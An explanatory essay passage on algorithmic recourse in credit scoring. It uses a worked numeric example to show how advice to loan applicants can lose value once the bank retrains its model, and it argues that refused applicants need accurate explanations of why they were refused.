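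Bad advice can stop working once enough people follow it, which matters even to an applicant who only wants the loan. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) studies a bank that recommends actions to applicants and then retrains its model on the results.

A simplified version of their model shows the problem. Suppose each £1,000 of savings adds 2 points to an applicant's score and improves her expected repayment by the same amount. Each extra credit card adds 1 point, because people whom other lenders trust tend to have more cards, but opening one does nothing for repayment. Saving $s$ thousand pounds costs her effort worth $4s^2$ points, and opening $c$ cards costs $c^2/2$. The bank recommends the combination that maximises

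$$2s + c - 4s^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}c^2,$$

which is to save £250 and open one card. Her score rises by 1.5 points, but only 0.5 of that reflects better repayment.

If everyone follows this advice and the bank refits its model as a weighted sum plus a constant, the weights stay the same and the constant falls by 1. Applicants who followed the advice keep a gain of only 0.5 points. A new applicant who hasn't opened a card starts 1 point lower than she would have before, although she is no less likely to repay.

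Avasarala and colleagues prove that repeated retraining settles on a stable model if applicants don't respond too strongly to the scores. In their experiments on credit data, accounting for the real effects of people's actions reduced the incentive to game the model. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) advises against relying on standard counterfactual explanations, because applicants who follow them may still fail once their actions have changed the model. Advice that leads to improvement can remain valid under a wide range of conditions.

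Some applicants, however, don't need to improve. If the network refuses someone who would have repaid the loan, she needs to show that the bank made a mistake. As König and colleagues accept, this requires an explanation that accurately identifies what led the network to refuse her. If the bank only tells her to save more, she won't find out that it marked her down for having too few credit cards.
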